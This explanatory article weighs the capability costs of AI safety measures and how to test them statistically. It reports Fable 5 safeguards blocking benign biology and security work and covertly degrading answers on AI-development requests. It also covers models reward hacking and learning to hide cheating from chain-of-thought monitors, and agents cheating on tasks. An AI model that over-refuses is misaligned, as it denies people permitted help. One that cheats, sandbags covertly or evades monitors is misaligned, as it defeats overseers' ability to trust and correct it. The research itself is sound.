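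Filters can lower a benchmark score if enough of the benchmark falls in a restricted field. They also make scores harder to interpret. On one test of computer use, Anthropic counted every task that triggered Fable's safeguards as a failure, while on most other tests an Opus model completed such tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their test prompts were refused or sent to Opus 4.8.

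### Biology and security

Biologists were affected most at first. The launch-week news report describes Claude switching to the weaker model when someone asked basic questions about cancer. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. Anthropic acknowledged that "many users have complained" that the safeguards were too broad.

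Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argues that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the filter. If that is right, Anthropic chose to make the model less useful to biologists rather than delay it for everybody, and even the biologists were no worse off than if the company had waited. They still lost a great deal compared with having an unfiltered Fable 5. Outsiders can't check how long the delay would have been.

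The August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework benefited most. The later announcement of Fable 5.1 applies the same 85% only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both announcements say that professional research is still restricted. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to an Opus model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* does not recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development.

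Progress on security work was less steady. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published at the end of June 2026, Anthropic explains that its classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A new classifier added that month flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. In September Anthropic announced that interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, had fallen by about 60%. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them, so the drop alone doesn't show that the filters got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

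On its help page, Anthropic still tells people doing routine security work to expect "high fallback rates", without giving a number. According to the page, the classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, even when the block comes before any answer.

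Fable 5 at first hid its safeguards on requests for help with developing advanced AI models. Willison (2026), a blog post, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The same model would respond, but less effectively. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic retreated after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The help page now lists these requests among those that visibly fall back to another model. Hiding the safeguards made the loss of legitimate help harder to measure, because users can report a refusal or a change of model, but they can't easily tell a deliberately poor answer from an unintentional one.

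### Access for verified professionals

Better classifiers can't remove all of this loss, because a security worker and a criminal may send exactly the same request. Knowing who is asking helps tell them apart, so Anthropic has set up two schemes that relax the filters for people it has checked.

The Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers access to certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which had enrolled its first participants by September 2026, offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and keeps the other safeguards in place. Verification matters for the older models too, because Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now fall back to Opus 4.8 in the same way.

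The schemes should recover most of the lost help for people whose applications are accepted, but they don't help people who don't qualify or can't prove what work they do. As of September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, so a virologist in Nairobi would still have been using Opus.

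## What does it cost to monitor a model's reasoning and have people oversee its actions?

A developer can also make a model safer by monitoring it, without changing its training or blocking its answers. Monitoring matters most for agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the agent's chain of thought and actions, and running it takes compute. The developer may also have to give up training that would make the reasoning harder to read, or choose a less efficient model that writes out more of its reasoning. If people must approve the agent's actions, the agent has to wait for them.

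### Running the monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that OpenAI ran while training one of its most advanced reasoning models. The model earned rewards for making a set of software tests pass, and it found two ways to pass them without doing the work. Earning a reward through a loophole is called reward hacking.

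The monitor was GPT-4o, prompted to look for cheating. It caught 95% of the instances of the two hacks when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Reading the reasoning made little difference to false alarms. About 77% of the alarms concerned one of the two hacks, compared with 81% without the reasoning, and some of the other alarms were for other kinds of cheating.

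GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model it monitored, so a monitor can use less compute than the agent. The compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters. A monitor that read everything once would therefore add about 10% to the compute if it had a tenth as many parameters as the agent, and would roughly double it if it were as large as the agent. For comparison, Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests added between 1% and 24%.

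OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors generally did better with more compute, whether it was used to run a larger monitor or to let the monitor reason for longer. Longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers.

A developer can reserve the checks that use the most compute for suspicious cases. In preliminary tests, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor their new chains of thought. This made misbehaviour and other properties easier to detect, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Asking these questions about one task in a hundred adds little compute.

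### Giving up training on the chain of thought

If a monitor can spot cheating in a model's reasoning, developers could penalise the model during training whenever the monitor flags cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced agent, using programming tasks they had made easy to cheat on, and trained a second agent on the same tasks without the penalty.

Early in training, the penalty clearly helped. The penalized agent solved more problems honestly than the agent trained without the penalty, and it cheated no more often. With further training, it still solved more problems honestly and cheated less overall, but it continued to cheat at a significant rate, and its chain of thought no longer showed this. The monitor read only the chain of thought, so it missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

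Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers accept a "monitorability tax" by not applying strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought. Developers give up some capability, and some apparent good behaviour, to keep the reasoning useful to a monitor. Baker and colleagues also use the term, for which they cite an earlier source, more broadly to cover models that are slightly less capable or use more compute each time they run.

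The loss depends on whether the developer can detect cheating. The researchers knew when their agent was cheating because they had built the tasks to reveal it. A developer with such a test for every task could stop training at the right moment and get what Baker and colleagues call a "more performant and equally safe model". Without such tests, the developer can't tell when training has stopped improving the agent's behaviour and started teaching it to hide its cheating.

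Another option is to leave training alone and use the monitor to reject answers after deployment. Baker and colleagues simulated this by letting an agent try each problem up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Midway through training, the agent without the penalty often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts, so a developer would have to pay for all of them without getting a usable answer. These tasks were easy to cheat on, though, so an agent doing ordinary work should need far fewer attempts.

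OpenAI has adopted a version of the recommendation. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, write that the company aims to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought and to report monitorability when it releases new reasoning models. Even avoiding such pressure takes some engineering, and OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models. It concluded that this probably did not affect monitorability substantially, and the reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* was largely persuaded.

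Some training on the chain of thought may make it easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its answer. The model attempts each question several times, and the reward for an attempt is roughly

ln(probability of the answer given its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer given the reasoning in each attempt)

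If an answer has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning that led to it, and an average probability of 0.4 across the reasoning from all the attempts, the reward is ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If the answer is equally likely given any of the reasoning, the reward is zero, because the reasoning contains no information about it. Training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. A further constraint discourages changes to which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, since the model could otherwise develop a private code.

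They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to hide its cheating on programming problems. The table shows what the constraint adds.

| Version of the model | Cheating caught | False alarms on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New training without the constraint | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New training with the constraint | 37.4% | 3.9% |

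The constrained version also solved the most problems honestly (48.6%), while the unconstrained one solved far fewer. For this model at least, the training made the reasoning more informative without reducing capability. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, so the training only partly fixed the problem.

### A smaller model that thinks for longer

OpenAI's study uses "monitorability tax" to mean the downside of choosing a different model to make monitoring easier. A large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A smaller model may reach the same answer by writing a longer chain of thought, which gives a monitor more to read.

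The researchers built 13 evaluations spanning 24 test environments. Some change the question, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few known solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

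The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81. One that flags every case scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

To study the effect of size, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. They then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability. They measured capability by the average score on three benchmarks in the same subjects.

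In general, a developer who planned to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at high effort, which would be similarly capable and easier to monitor. OpenAI describes the tax for doing this in two ways. If capability stays the same, the tax is the extra inference compute the smaller model uses. If the developer would otherwise have spent that compute on letting the large model think longer, the tax is the small gain in score that the large model would have made.

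Suppose a large model has four times as many parameters as a small one. The large model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, and the small one needs 10,000 to do equally well. Compute is roughly parameters times tokens, so the small model uses 2.5 times as much (10,000 ÷ 4,000). The monitor also needs more compute because it has ten times as much reasoning to read.

These numbers are invented. OpenAI's article gives no figure for the tax and says only that the loss of capability is small. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, perhaps by chance. They tested capability on the kinds of task the models had trained on, and a large model may have a bigger advantage on unfamiliar work. They also didn't account for how long users wait, although 10,000 tokens from a small model may well take longer than 1,000 from a large one.

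The study also had a flaw in how it scored the tests that change the question. As Guan and colleagues explain, the researchers kept every question on which the change seemed to affect the model's answers. With 30 attempts in each condition, a change that has no effect will still seem to have one about half the time, and a monitor can't detect an influence that isn't there. The corrected method uses some of the attempts to decide which questions to keep and the rest to calculate the score. With this method, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be an artefact. The comparison of model sizes used the older method, so some of its differences may be noise too.

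### Is readable reasoning less accurate?

Experiments on training models to explain themselves have had mixed results. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. Its solutions became easier to check, but it was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on each step of a solution gave better results in mathematics than feedback on the final answer alone.

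These results are compatible because they concern different goals. Feedback on each step identifies where the model went wrong, which should help it find the answer, while requiring that a weak reader can follow the solution may rule out methods that work. Step-by-step feedback also doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that their penalty for suspicious thoughts also supervised the reasoning process, and it made the reasoning less informative.

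Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) made the largest comparison of existing models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission puzzles. They gave part of each chain to a much weaker model and checked whether it could finish the problem. A chain is more useful by this measure if the weaker model tends to succeed after seeing less of it.

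They also tested whether small monitors could tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. The last column shows the monitors' scores, from 0 to 1, on mathematics problems that most of the models got wrong. The score combines the share of errors the monitors caught with the share of their alarms that were right.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models | Score of small monitors |
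|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th of 12 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th | 0.63 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.85 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest for usefulness. This is true of the most accurate model, but the third and fourth most accurate rank first and third. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, but ranking the 12 models by their overall accuracy and usefulness in the paper's table gives about −0.17. With so few models, either figure could easily be due to chance.

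Usefulness correlates much more strongly with length (0.68). OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second for usefulness, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh. Among these models, the main drawback of useful reasoning seems to be the extra compute rather than a loss of accuracy. The link with length fits OpenAI's finding that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor.

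Readable steps also help only if the monitor has the knowledge to check them. In mathematics, the monitors raised fewer false alarms on models whose reasoning was more useful to weaker models, even after the researchers controlled for length. This link disappeared on the science questions, probably because small monitors lacked the facts needed to check even clear reasoning.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of how the readability of a model's reasoning changes during reinforcement learning, also found no consistent trade-off. A small DeepSeek model's reasoning in mathematics became easier to monitor as its scores rose, but in other subjects the relationship was often negative. For Qwen3-4B, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in programming. Training the DeepSeek model only to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its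 tasks.

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have a reason to shorten it. Anwar and colleagues tested the effect of doing so by training GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with less reasoning. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4, based on whether it included all the necessary steps and whether a person could follow it. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

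They then applied their training for informative reasoning. The table shows how much of the lost monitorability this training restored and how much of the token savings remained.

| Test | Lost monitorability restored | Token saving kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 56% | 80% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 24% | 73% |

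On the science questions, the model regained more than half of what it had lost by giving up a fifth of the saving. The science test overlaps with the questions used in training, so the other two tests are better evidence. The model's scores on those two tests stayed the same or improved. In competition mathematics, the model gave up more than a quarter of the saving but regained less than a quarter of what it had lost.

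### Hidden reasoning

A model can reason without writing by using its activations, the internal numbers it calculates on the way to each token. If models can reason better this way, a developer that requires readable, written reasoning would give up the added capability.

This became a practical question when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, runs some of the model's layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so the model can do more calculation without a longer chain of thought. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) described safety researchers' concern that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

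OpenAI's own tests show that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, according to the essay *astra is hard to monitor*. The company attributes this to greater capability, not to changes in architecture. The cause affects how much performance a developer must give up to make the model's reasoning readable again. If the cause is recurrent depth, an architectural technique, the developer loses only the performance it adds, but if the cause is greater capability, the only certain way to restore readability is to use a less capable model.

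There is some evidence for both explanations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought after some changes in architecture, and also when the pretrained model is better at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence that models built on better predictors can do more without writing out their reasoning. Better prediction is the main aim of pretraining, so developers are unlikely to give it up to make monitoring easier.

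But a model that can reason silently may not do so on hard tasks, and silent reasoning may not be more efficient. OpenAI calls the ability to reason silently an imperfect proxy for monitorability. None of these sources compares hidden and written reasoning at equal compute. A fair test would train two models on the same text, one with recurrent depth and one without, and let the ordinary model spend the saved compute on a longer chain of thought. If the ordinary model did equally well, giving up recurrent depth would not reduce capability. If it needed three times as much compute to do equally well, the compute multiple for readable reasoning would be 3.

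Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Developers can do this much more easily if they know how much capability each decision gains or loses.

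### Waiting for people

How much human approval slows an agent down depends on how many actions need approval, how long people take to respond, and whether the agent can keep working while it waits. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions on a task and has to stop for two minutes whenever one needs approval. If every action needs approval, the task takes two hours longer. If only the three riskiest do, it takes six minutes longer.

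The same delay matters more as agents get faster. If a task takes an agent an hour and approvals add 15 minutes, the task takes 25% longer. If a newer agent does the same work in 10 minutes, those approvals make it take 150% longer. Companies will therefore face growing pressure to require fewer approvals, even if the agents are no safer.

A monitor can reduce the delay by sending only suspicious work to a person, but people then spend time reviewing false alarms. At the rates found in Anwar and colleagues' experiment on hidden cheating, the monitor would wrongly flag about 390 of 10,000 honest solutions from the model trained with the constraint, and 2,010 of 10,000 from the model trained without it. If each review takes five minutes, that is about 33 hours of work compared with 168. The monitor also catches more of the cheating by the model trained without the constraint (54.5% compared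 with 37.4%), so a company has to decide whether the extra detection is worth another 135 hours of review.

Asking people to approve fewer actions may also be safer if they pay more attention to each one. Someone who sees hundreds of harmless requests for every harmful one has little reason to read them closely, and may start approving them automatically. The agent still has to wait, but the approvals no longer provide much protection. A fair measurement of human oversight would therefore record how many harmful actions people stopped, how long their reviews took, and how much of the work the agent finished.

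### Safety roles in teams of agents

Developers can also assign oversight to another agent, which responds faster than a person. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this with five of Anthropic's models. In the basic team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Teams of agents generally caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the difference was 59 percentage points.

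Approval by other agents did not reliably improve safety. In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each programmer's part before the programmer could finish it, but these teams were still less safe than a single agent, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. This kind of approval adds work and delay, and here it added little safety.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the five models. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager increased the gain to 32 points. The teams with a lead were more likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. In the basic teams, agents tended to work only on their own parts and treat the overall result as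 someone else's job.

Srinivasan and colleagues also report a business score based on cost, but it can't show whether the safety lead made the team less capable. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. A team can treat at most 14 patients within the budget, which is an average of $1,000 per patient, so even a perfect program would catch only half of the sepsis cases. Catching 27 would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

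A safer program therefore has to cost more once it catches more than half of the cases. The 26-point lead in safety is equivalent to about seven more sepsis patients treated, which adds roughly $260 to the average cost if the number of unnecessary treatments stays the same. That increase comes from treating more sick people and doesn't measure how well the agents program. Measuring a capability tax would require comparing how many cases each program catches when the programs treat the same number of patients.

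The other tasks don't settle the question either. One team built a news recommender, and the articles with the most views were mostly misinformation, so safety and business success again conflicted by design. The safety lead alone made no clear difference, but the lead and the specification together reduced misinformation by about 8 points. In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals, and a language model graded them separately for ethics and business quality. Comparing the grades could show whether an ethics lead makes proposals less useful, but the main results cover only ethics.

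A safety lead might improve a team's work, because testing the finished program also finds ordinary mistakes. But the lead uses extra compute, and a team of nine agents already uses more than a single agent would. On the sepsis task, a single agent was about as safe as a team with a safety lead, so a developer should first check that the team does the job better.

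## How should a claimed capability tax be tested?

Many of the losses reported so far could be caused by something other than the safety constraint. Some baselines were poorly tuned or had never learned to follow instructions, and some studies compared a safer system with a different, less safe one. A better test compares versions of one system that differ only in the constraint, and its designers decide before seeing any results how large a loss would matter.

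### Deciding in advance what counts as a loss

The plan should name the constraint, the task, the unit and a margin, which is the largest loss the researchers would accept. For example, the researchers might hypothesize that training on a given set of 1,000 refusals lowers accuracy on graduate-level science questions by less than 2 percentage points. They should set the margin before they see the result, because otherwise they could choose one that the result already satisfies.

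Researchers rarely set a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save computation, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 sources stated a margin in advance, and ten gave no number with the claim. Claiming "negligible degradation" from compression is the same kind of claim as "no safety tax" from a safety constraint. In the wider field, a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

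The right margin depends on the use. A one-point fall in accuracy, from 96% to 95%, means 25% more errors, which would matter to a hospital but probably not to someone drafting emails.

The plan should also specify how the answers will be marked. Singh raised a model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that picks out the final answer from the model's text. Safety training often changes how a model words its answers, so a marking rule that suits the original model's style could show a capability tax where none exists.

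### Giving both versions the same chances

Both arms of an experiment, meaning the versions of the system being compared, should start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. If both then receive further training, they should get the same amount of data and compute, and the researchers should put equal effort into tuning each arm's settings. The comparisons of interpretable models on tabular data showed how much unequal tuning can distort a result.

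Training settings affect safety as well as capability. Zhang and colleagues found that a very low learning rate slightly improved a model's reasoning accuracy after safety training, but many more attacks succeeded. Researchers who tune for accuracy alone may therefore end up with a constraint that preserves capability but provides little protection.

Each arm of the test needs more than one training run, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Singh compared two compression methods in eight combinations of model and benchmark, repeating each comparison with five random samples of the data used to calibrate the methods. In five of the eight, changing the sample could reverse which method scored higher. Differences between safety methods could be just as sensitive to chance. Testing several model sizes also matters, because alignment training lowered the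 scores of Anthropic's small models but not its large ones.

Two checks on the experiment itself take little extra work and seem uncommon. The first compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. The second introduces changes with a known effect, to show that the test can detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a design that includes both. Someone testing for a capability tax could damage a copy of the model until it loses about two points, then check whether the test detects the loss.

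### A third arm with harmless training

The control that studies of the tax most often lack is a model that gets just as much further training on harmless material. Any further training can overwrite something useful. A study that compares a model only before and after safety training counts all of that damage as the price of safety, and *SAVeR²* does so by definition, attributing the whole drop to safety alignment. With a third arm, the drop splits in two:

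score before − score after safety training = (score before − score after harmless training) + (score after harmless training − score after safety training)

Suppose a model scores 60% before fine-tuning, 56% after fine-tuning on harmless data and 55% after safety training. The total drop is five points, but only one comes from the safety content. Before attributing the drop to refusals, the developer should look for a fine-tuning method that reduces capability less.

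The control can also reveal a tax that a before-and-after comparison would miss. Suppose a model scores 60% both before and after safety training, but 63% after the same amount of training on harmless examples. The before-and-after comparison shows no loss, but the developer could have gained three points by training on the harmless examples instead.

Huang and colleagues measured their losses of 7 and 31 points against the model before safety training, so those figures include any damage that 1,000 harmless examples would have done with the same settings. Xie and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy just by rewording the safety examples, so part of the damage came from how the examples were written. Zhao and colleagues came closest to the full design. They gave some models safety examples and others the same number of general examples, and the safety examples did no more harm.

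Training on harmless data can have surprisingly large effects. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that models gave more harmful responses after training on harmless answers written by people than after training on their own answers to the same questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines how training on bad advice in a few subjects makes a model misbehave more widely. Training on a harmless mixture with the same number of tokens and steps produced some of the same effect, which the researchers had to subtract.

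The control data has to match the safety data in everything except its safety content. If another model wrote the refusals, it should also write the harmless answers. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), which studies side effects of training, uses control arms with the same prompts, answer vocabulary, number and order of examples, and amount of training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also keeps the prompts, subject and format fixed and changes only the responses.

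Refusal training is hard to control for, because a control that kept the same harmful prompts but changed the responses would have to answer them, and that training would not be harmless. The nearest substitute is probably a set of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, with full answers. The control should also match the length of the responses. For the DirectRefusal dataset, for example, it should pair harmless questions with one fixed thought and a short answer. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model lost accuracy because it learned to refuse or because it learned to stop thinking.

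Mixing harmless examples into the safety data improves the safety training but doesn't provide a control for it. Zhang and colleagues added 100 such examples and found far less over-refusal.

### Comparing at equal safety

Suppose one method leaves a model 60% accurate and safe on 98% of harmful requests, while another leaves it 62% accurate and safe on 90%. The second method may have the lower tax, or it may just be applied less strongly. To find out, researchers have to vary the strength of each method, by changing the number of safety examples or the threshold of a filter, and plot accuracy against safety. They can then compare the methods at the same level of safety. They can also see whether the last few points of safety reduce accuracy more than all the earlier ones, which would help a developer choose a setting.

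The safety score must not reward a model for being useless. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested phone-operating agents at 700 risky moments, such as when a request to download a song leads to a payment page. An agent there could act safely (ask the user first), act unsafely (pay), or do nothing useful.

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | No harm done |
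|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

AutoGLM seldom managed to do anything relevant, yet it scores as slightly the safer agent in the last column. If safety training made an agent similarly ineffective, a test that counted only harmful actions would record the lost capability as a gain in safety.

Some safety benchmarks have a similar flaw. R-Judge asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

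### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the systems with and without the safety constraint were equally capable. With few questions, only a large difference would be surprising. On a 30-question exam, one answer is worth 3.3 points, so a significance test would usually miss a real loss of three points. A researcher who wants to report no capability loss can therefore make that result more likely by using an exam with few questions.

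A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the loss is at least as large as the margin unless the researcher can rule that out. The researcher calculates an upper limit that the true loss would exceed in only 5% of repeated experiments, and checks whether that limit is below the margin.

Suppose researchers set a margin of 2 points, the smallest loss they care about. If the measured loss is 0.5 points and the upper confidence limit is 1.4, the constraint passes. If the measured loss is 0.5 points but the upper limit is 3.1, the test is inconclusive, although many papers would report "no significant difference". If the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 1.8 points, the tax is real but smaller than the margin.

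An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin, using a second one-sided test. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) explains that a non-inferiority test amounts to setting the limit on gains so far away that it never matters. A non-inferiority test suits the question of a tax because only a loss of capability would count as one.

### How many questions a test needs

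*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. When both models answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy, so the noise comes only from questions that exactly one model gets right. If these make up a share d of the n questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n).

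To pass, the measured loss has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin δ. If the true loss is zero, chance will still push the measured loss up in some experiments. For the test to pass 80% of the time, the margin needs to be another 0.842 standard errors wide. Setting δ equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × d / δ² = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / δ² ≈ 6.18 × d / δ²

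where α is the 5% risk of passing a constraint whose loss equals the margin, and β is the 20% risk of failing one with no loss.

| Share of questions on which exactly one arm is right | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 questions | 770 | 340 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,550 | 690 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 1,370 |

With d at 10%, a 30-question exam can rule out only losses of roughly 14 points or more. The 198 graduate-level science questions that many studies of reasoning models use can rule out losses of about 5.6 points or more. Supporting a claim that safety training lowered such scores by only a point or two, or not at all, therefore takes far more questions than most of these studies had.

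These numbers assume that the constraint causes no loss. If the true loss is half a point and the margin is one point, the gap between them is half as large, so the test needs four times as many questions, or about 24,700.

Pairing still greatly reduces the number of questions needed. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) uses a formula for independent groups, which replaces d with 2p(1 − p), where p is the expected accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, with the same error risks as above, a margin of one point would require about 19,800 questions per arm, compared with 6,200 with pairing.

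d must be measured in a trial run, because it can't be inferred from the scores or the difficulty of the test. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had identical scores in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The typical d was 4.8% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and 14% on the easier MMLU, so MMLU needs nearly three times as many questions. Safety training may well change more answers than compression does.

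Singh uses the same formula for equivalence tests, but it underestimates the number of questions they need. Both one-sided tests have to pass, and at that sample size both pass only about 60% of the time when the models are truly equal. Reaching 80% takes about 38% more questions. The formula is correct for non-inferiority tests.

Asking each question several times also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can reveal much smaller differences. The analysis has to group answers by question, though. Treating 64 answers to each of 30 questions as 1,920 independent results would make the error bars far too narrow. Adding more questions also doesn't make up for training each arm only once.

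Researchers should say in advance which benchmark they will use to test for a capability tax. Someone who runs ten and reports the largest drop will often find a tax by chance. The same problem affects model rankings. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison and corrected for the number of tests, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

### What comparisons between companies cannot show

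In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

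Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs. The rate for SpaceX's Grok 4.7 was 50.9%, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anyone who needs an agent for this kind of work has a good reason to prefer Astra.

The gap between Astra's and Grok's cheating rates can't be used to measure a capability tax, because the two models also differ in size, training data, compute and developer. Whichever model was better at mathematics, the result wouldn't show whether honesty reduces capability. Greater capability may itself reduce cheating, since an agent that can do a task properly has less need to cheat. Cheating rates also vary widely among models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.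 To measure the tax, OpenAI would have to train Astra twice from the same checkpoint, once with whatever discourages cheating and once without it.

Comparing dozens of models doesn't solve the problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave 26 chat models a single capability score based on about a dozen benchmarks, then correlated that score with their scores on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rank the models identically, and −1 means that they rank them in reverse.

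| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks that elicit harmful answers | −0.31 |
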